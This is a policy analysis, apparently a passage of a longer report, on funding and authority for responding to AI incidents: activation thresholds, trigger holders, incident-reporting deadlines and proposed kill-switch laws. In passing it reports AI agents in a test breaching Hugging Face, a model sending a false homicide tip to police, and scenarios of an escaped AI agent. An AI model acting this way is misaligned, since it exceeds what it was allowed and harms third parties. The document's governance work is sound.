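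The prospect of a bill could also discourage a developer from calling for help. A reasonable compromise would be to waive the cost of the first investigation for any company that reports an incident within a day, and charge the full cost to any company that hides one. The waiver would lose some money, but early reporting is probably worth more.

The most workable mix is probably to start with public money now, cover the standing costs with a levy once Congress has agreed whom to charge, and refill the fund by billing companies at fault. Waiting for the levy before hiring the duty team would be a mistake, because agreeing on who owes $3.6 million could easily take longer than setting up the whole response.

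## Who should hold the trigger

Someone has to decide, usually on thin evidence, whether an event is serious enough to spend the money. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar decision on 27 June, when they advised after an alert that the test could continue. A government could give the decision to the head of government, a minister, a technical agency, an official on the scene, an independent panel, an international body or the AI company itself, or it could replace judgment with a fixed formula. The choice depends partly on how sure the trigger holder needs to be, and paying for investigators requires much less certainty than shutting a model down.

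### How sure is sure enough

Suppose that sending a response team costs $5 million, and that the team would avoid $200 million of harm if the incident is real. The government spends the $5 million either way. If *p* is the probability that the incident is real, sending the team pays off on average when *p* × $200 million is more than $5 million. In general, the trigger holder should act when

*p* > cost of acting ÷ loss avoided.

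In this example the threshold is 5 ÷ 200, or 2.5%. If every alert had exactly that probability of being real, 39 out of 40 call-outs would be false alarms. The policy would still break even, because the 40 call-outs would cost $200 million and one of them would avoid $200 million of harm. A government that wants officials to follow the rule has to tell them and the public to expect false alarms.

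The loss avoided includes only the harm that acting would prevent. If thieves have already copied a model's weights abroad and the team could prevent only $10 million of the damage, the threshold for acting rises to 50%.

Shutting down a widely used model costs far more than sending a team. If a shutdown would cost the developer and its customers $100 million, officials with the same $200 million at stake should be at least 50% sure before ordering it. A shutdown is also harder to undo, because customers can't recover the days they lost, while an agency that cancels a contract keeps whatever it hasn't spent.

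A shutdown can also affect more people than officials intended. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two new Anthropic models after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

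Money can buy the evidence needed for the more drastic decision. Suppose an alert has a 10% chance of being a real incident, which is enough to send investigators but not to shut anything down. Suppose also that investigators confirm 90% of real incidents and mistakenly confirm 5% of false alarms. If they confirm this one, the probability rises to

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 67%,

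and a shutdown is justified. If they don't confirm it, the probability falls to about 1%, and the agency should call them back.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities precisely for AI incidents, and the loss avoided is just as uncertain. But the bar for releasing money stays below the bar for a shutdown across a wide range of losses. If the loss avoided is between $50 million and $1 billion, the bar for the $5 million team is between 10% and 0.5%. The bar for the $100 million shutdown is at least 10%, and if the loss avoided is less than $100 million, the shutdown isn't worth its cost even if the incident is certain.

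### The trigger holder's own costs

The rule counts everyone's costs, but whoever holds the trigger mainly weighs their own. Suppose a developer holds it and would bear the full $100 million cost of a shutdown, but only $20 million of the $200 million of harm from an incident. Shutting down would then never be in its financial interest, even if the incident were certain to be real. Liability can help by making the developer bear more of the harm. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, and if a court made the company pay for the harm, it would have a stronger reason to shut down next time.

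Officials have the opposite problem with small payments. They may have to explain to an auditor why they spent $500,000 on a false alarm, but if they wait a day, they can usually say the evidence was unclear. The table gives rough judgments of how each candidate would do.

| Trigger holder | Speed | Knowledge of the incident | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Hours to weeks | Second-hand | Electoral motives |
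| Minister | Hours to days | Second-hand | Fear of the political cost of declaring an emergency |
| Technical agency | Hours | Good if it has tested the model | Needs developers' cooperation |
| On-scene official | Minutes to hours | Good at one site | May not see the wider attack |
| Independent panel | Days | Good if members are specialists | Has to meet and agree |
| International body | Days to months | Depends on governments' reports | Pressure from member states |
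| AI company | Minutes | Best | Bears the cost of stopping but little of the harm |
| Fixed formula | Hours to months | Only what it measures | Misses what its designers didn't foresee |

An on-scene official works well for oil spills because a spill has a particular location. An attack by AI agents may involve a developer in California, servers in Virginia and a hospital in Ohio, so the closest equivalent is a duty officer who receives reports from all three. A funding formula avoids electoral motives, but it can delay payment for months while an epidemic spreads, as happened with the pandemic bonds.

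### Swing states and disaster declarations

The best evidence on electoral motives comes from the United States, where the president decides whether a flood or storm counts as a disaster. The economists Thomas Garrett and Russell Sobel found that in the 1990s, presidents declared disasters more often in states that were politically important to them, and that states with members on the congressional committees overseeing FEMA received more relief money. Using their models, they estimated that politics rather than need explained nearly half of all disaster relief.

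Andrew Reeves, a political scientist, studied presidential disaster declarations from 1981 to 2004 and found that a highly competitive state could expect about twice as many as an uncompetitive one. Voters also seemed to reward presidents for them, with a single declaration adding more than a percentage point to the president's vote in that state.

Both studies are observational and adjust for need using imperfect measures of damage. Garrett and Sobel's estimate of one half depends heavily on how well their models make that adjustment. But both studies found that politically important states get more declarations, and the motive for favoring those states is obvious.

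The bias would probably be weaker for AI incidents if the money went to forensic firms under contract, because a president gains few votes by sending analysts to read server logs. If the fund also compensated hospitals and schools in particular states, the president's incentive would be much the same as for floods. This is a good reason to let a technical agency release money for investigators and to keep compensation out of the fund.

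### Why the WHO declares emergencies late

International bodies have a different problem, because declaring an emergency may anger the affected countries and damage their economies. Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's director-general can declare a global health emergency after consulting an expert committee. The WHO reported the West African Ebola outbreak in March 2014 but didn't declare an emergency until 8 August. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press showed that senior officials had discussed a declaration in June but worried about these effects.

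The committee met four times about the outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo before the WHO declared an emergency in July 2019. By then the outbreak had lasted almost a year and killed more than 1,600 people. In January 2020 the committee was divided over COVID-19, and the WHO declared an emergency a week later. Lucia Mullen and colleagues reviewed the committees' public statements and found that they had applied the legal criteria inconsistently.

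Asking experts for advice doesn't have to cause delay. In July 2022 a majority of the World Health Organization's emergency committee opposed declaring an emergency over mpox, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. A single decision-maker can overrule a panel that is too cautious, but can also ignore good advice.

The WHO's emergency fund has been much faster because it does not require a global declaration. It paid for Congo's Ebola response in May 2018, ten days before the expert committee decided that the outbreak was not a global emergency. An organisation can evidently spend a small sum quickly even if it is slow to make an announcement with serious consequences. This is strong evidence against making the first payment for an AI incident depend on a public declaration, as payments from the US cyber fund do.

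Amendments to the regulations that took effect in September 2025 added a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. It is meant to make international action faster and fairer. But the WHO was slow to use its existing alarm, and adding a higher tier doesn't fix that. Negotiators considered a milder early alert but left it out of the final text. The United States rejected the amendments.

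### What a trigger holder would know, and when

An official can't act on an incident that nobody has reported. Several governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents, but their deadlines differ widely.

| Rule | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours | Applies from January 2027 |
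| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches | Voluntary, but one way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| US federal process | "Immediately" | Voluntary; officials began designing it in October 2026 |

Developers in California send their ordinary reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), through a confidential channel described in its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Urgent reports, due within 24 hours, go to an appropriate authority, which may be a police force, according to the statute as reproduced by CounselStack. Neither rule guarantees that a report reaches anyone who can pay for a response. A government that sets up an AI fund should have reports sent directly to the fund's duty officer.

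The federal government has no such law. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers in October that they must disclose incidents immediately. It then asked Emil Michael, a senior official in the Department of War, to design the disclosure process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

Reporting deadlines usually start when the developer discovers an incident, so they can't shorten the time before that. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the Hugging Face breach until 20 July, so a 24-hour rule would have required a report by 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public. Anthropic's model sent the false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company didn't notice until late September, and the police heard in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, most of which passed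 before the company noticed.

Developers also worry that a candid report will help someone sue them. Hoefer points out that a good report explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that under the EU code, reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That helps, but the facts in the report may still be useful in court.

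Another difficulty is deciding what to report. Ortega, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a structured argument, made up of specific claims, that the model is safe. One claim might be that the model can't help a technically skilled person who isn't a security expert to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate containment.

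This definition is attractive because it covers near-misses and settles much of the argument in advance. But the developer writes the claims, and a vague claim would make incidents easier to deny. The proposal also applies only to models the public can use, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

### Criteria that miss incidents

The wording of a trigger can also exclude the incidents it is meant to cover. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a flowchart of eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and applies them to ten documented incidents. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is and whether it can be undone. Three kinds of event lead to immediate escalation even without confirmed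 harm: a model helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of a model.

Five of the ten incidents qualified for escalation, including the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. Two led to a lower-level alert, and three led to no international response. The researchers also compared their criteria with existing laws and found four patterns that cause the laws to miss incidents.

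- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** Under California's law, as the researchers read it, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may know about the theft within hours but never learn what the thieves did with the file.
- **Judging each event separately.** The image generator in xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. Any one of them might rank as a moderate incident, while the total was severe.
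- **Using thresholds that nobody can apply in practice.** The EU's AI Act refers to infringements of obligations protecting fundamental rights, which a developer can't read off its logs. California's definition of catastrophic risk goes to the other extreme, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and so leaves out moderately severe incidents.
- **Looking for a single event.** Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The researchers suggest watching for abnormal changes in such figures, as banks do with fraud losses.

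The requirement that harm be confirmed matters most for emergency funding, because responders to a leak of model weights have to start before anyone uses the model. Judging events separately is also dangerous, because ten small intrusions at ten hospitals may be the start of one attack. Slow psychological harm is serious, but it doesn't need a fund that pays within hours.

The study is a useful check on legal wording but weak evidence about how well the eight criteria would work. The researchers wrote the criteria and judged the results themselves, and ten incidents are too few to estimate how often they would raise false alarms. One of the cases the researchers filtered out was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Requiring that confirmation is reasonable for an international AI response but too strict for a fund, as the Hugging Face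 breach showed.

### Who could order a shutdown

Several US proposals would give officials emergency powers over AI models, but none had become law by early December 2026.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the technical ability to shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists two of the triggers: a loss of control, or unintended conduct by the model that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

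Waiting for ten deaths means acting only once the harm is certain, which is rarely the right choice under the activation rule. The bill therefore depends heavily on how it defines a loss of control. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes this as the model taking a risky action that its developer didn't intend. This definition could trigger a response early enough to be useful, but it might also cover many minor mishaps, so a lot would depend on the detailed rules that CISA would write.

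The bill might not have covered the models behind the Hugging Face breach. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes it as applying to deployed models, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. At least one of the models in the breach was unreleased and running in a test. A shutdown order would also have come late, because OpenAI stopped the test the day it understood what was happening.

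A company that disobeyed an order would owe up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call. A developer earning more than about $7.3 billion a year from a model earns more than the maximum fine each day, so paying it could be cheaper than obeying. Most companies would presumably still comply, because openly defying the government in an emergency would have other consequences. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass the bill before its current term ends in January.

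The SAFE AI Act would give the power to a different department. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with due process for companies. A discussion draft followed within two weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that under this draft the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency halting orders, while most of the bill's other measures would wait 18 months. Government evaluators would eventually work inside AI companies, which would keep the secretary better informed than any reporting deadline. Until then, the secretary could stop a model but would depend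 mostly on its developer for the facts.

In California, a report from Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommends giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and requiring developers to have verified shutdown plans. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) does not name the official who would give the order. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state would use this power when companies refuse to contain a system themselves, and that developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. State legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

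If all three proposals became law, a company could receive orders from two federal departments and a state. It could usually obey several orders to stop at once, but one authority might want a model kept running so that investigators could watch it, while another wanted it shut off. Congress should say whose order prevails. The three sponsors present these powers as a way to stop dangerous models. Paying for responders is a separate task, and someone would still need to be able to do it on the day of the order.

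### A duty officer, then a minister

A tiered design gives each decision to someone who can make it in time and requires more evidence as the cost rises. The amounts and deadlines below are illustrative, and the last column assumes that acting would avoid $200 million of harm.

| Decision | Who decides | Expires after | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1 million for investigators | Duty officer at a technical agency | 7 days | 0.5% |
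| Up to $20 million for the response | Minister | 30 days | 10% |
| Shutdown costing $100 million | Minister, on the agency's written advice | 3 days | 50% |

Investigators alone may prevent much less than $200 million in harm, but even if they prevented just $40 million, the bar for the first $1 million would be only 2.5%. The duty officer would only have to judge that the alert is plausible and that somebody needs help.

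A minister may be asleep or on a plane, so the law should name deputies. It could also let the duty officer release a second $1 million if the minister hasn't decided within six hours.

Other emergency systems already use tiers. Chinese guidance on generative AI sorts incidents into four severity levels, according to Zhang and colleagues, and China's national emergency plan generally assigns more serious emergencies to higher levels of government. But a severity scale can delay the first payment if officials have to agree on the level before spending anything. Starting with a small fixed sum avoids this delay because officials can release it before they agree on how severe the incident is.

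Automatic expiry works only if renewal takes some effort. American presidents can renew a national emergency every year by publishing a notice, and the one declared during the Iran hostage crisis of 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. Congress could originally end such emergencies by a simple vote of both houses, but since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 it has needed the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. British emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or much sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them. An AI fund should likewise require someone other than the original trigger holder to approve an extension.

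Reviewers should judge a decision by what the duty officer knew at the time. To make this possible, the officer could write down the probability that the incident is real before each release of funds. If officers write "10%" in 50 cases, about five should turn out to be real. If none do, the officers are too nervous, and if 20 do, they are probably waiting too long. Collecting 50 cases could take years, so some would have to come from drills.

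### Abuse, industry influence and borders

Governments may be tempted to misuse emergency powers. A minister could shut down the model of a company that had criticised the government, or threaten to. This is a strong objection to a broad shutdown power but a much weaker one to a small fund that, for example, sends analysts to a hospital, because a minister can't easily use such a fund to punish a company. Chatham House, a London research institute, recommends that crisis powers come with predefined triggers, judicial limits and strict transparency. For a shutdown order, this could mean written reasons within a day and a hearing before a judge within three days. The company should normally have to obey in the meantime, because if an appeal suspended the order, the chance to contain the incident could pass before the appeal was decided.

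Industry influence is harder to prevent, because AI companies have most of the facts. Rif Saurous of METR, an independent testing group, told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The state's November report suggests that officials could assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

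The fund's rules can limit the companies' influence too. A developer, a victim or another agency should be able to ask the duty officer for money, but none of them should be able to block its release. The developer's evidence would still matter a great deal, but investigators could start work with the victim even if the developer said nothing.

Borders limit what any national trigger holder can do. If an American developer's agents attack a hospital in Poland, the Polish government can pay for analysts but can't order the developer to shut its model down. An international body could hold its own trigger, but the WHO's experience suggests that it would be slow, and governments would be even less willing to let it stop a valuable AI model than to let it announce an epidemic.

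Chatham House suggests starting with rapid-response teams from allied countries' AI safety institutes, which already test models together and have agreements with developers. These countries could also agree that one duty officer's alert is enough for another to release a first payment. The Polish officer could then call an American counterpart, who could pay for investigators near the developer that night without deciding who was to blame. Such an agreement wouldn't cover an incident involving a rival power. RAND's players thought an escaped AI agent would require rapid cooperation with China, and a hotline for that would have to exist before the incident.
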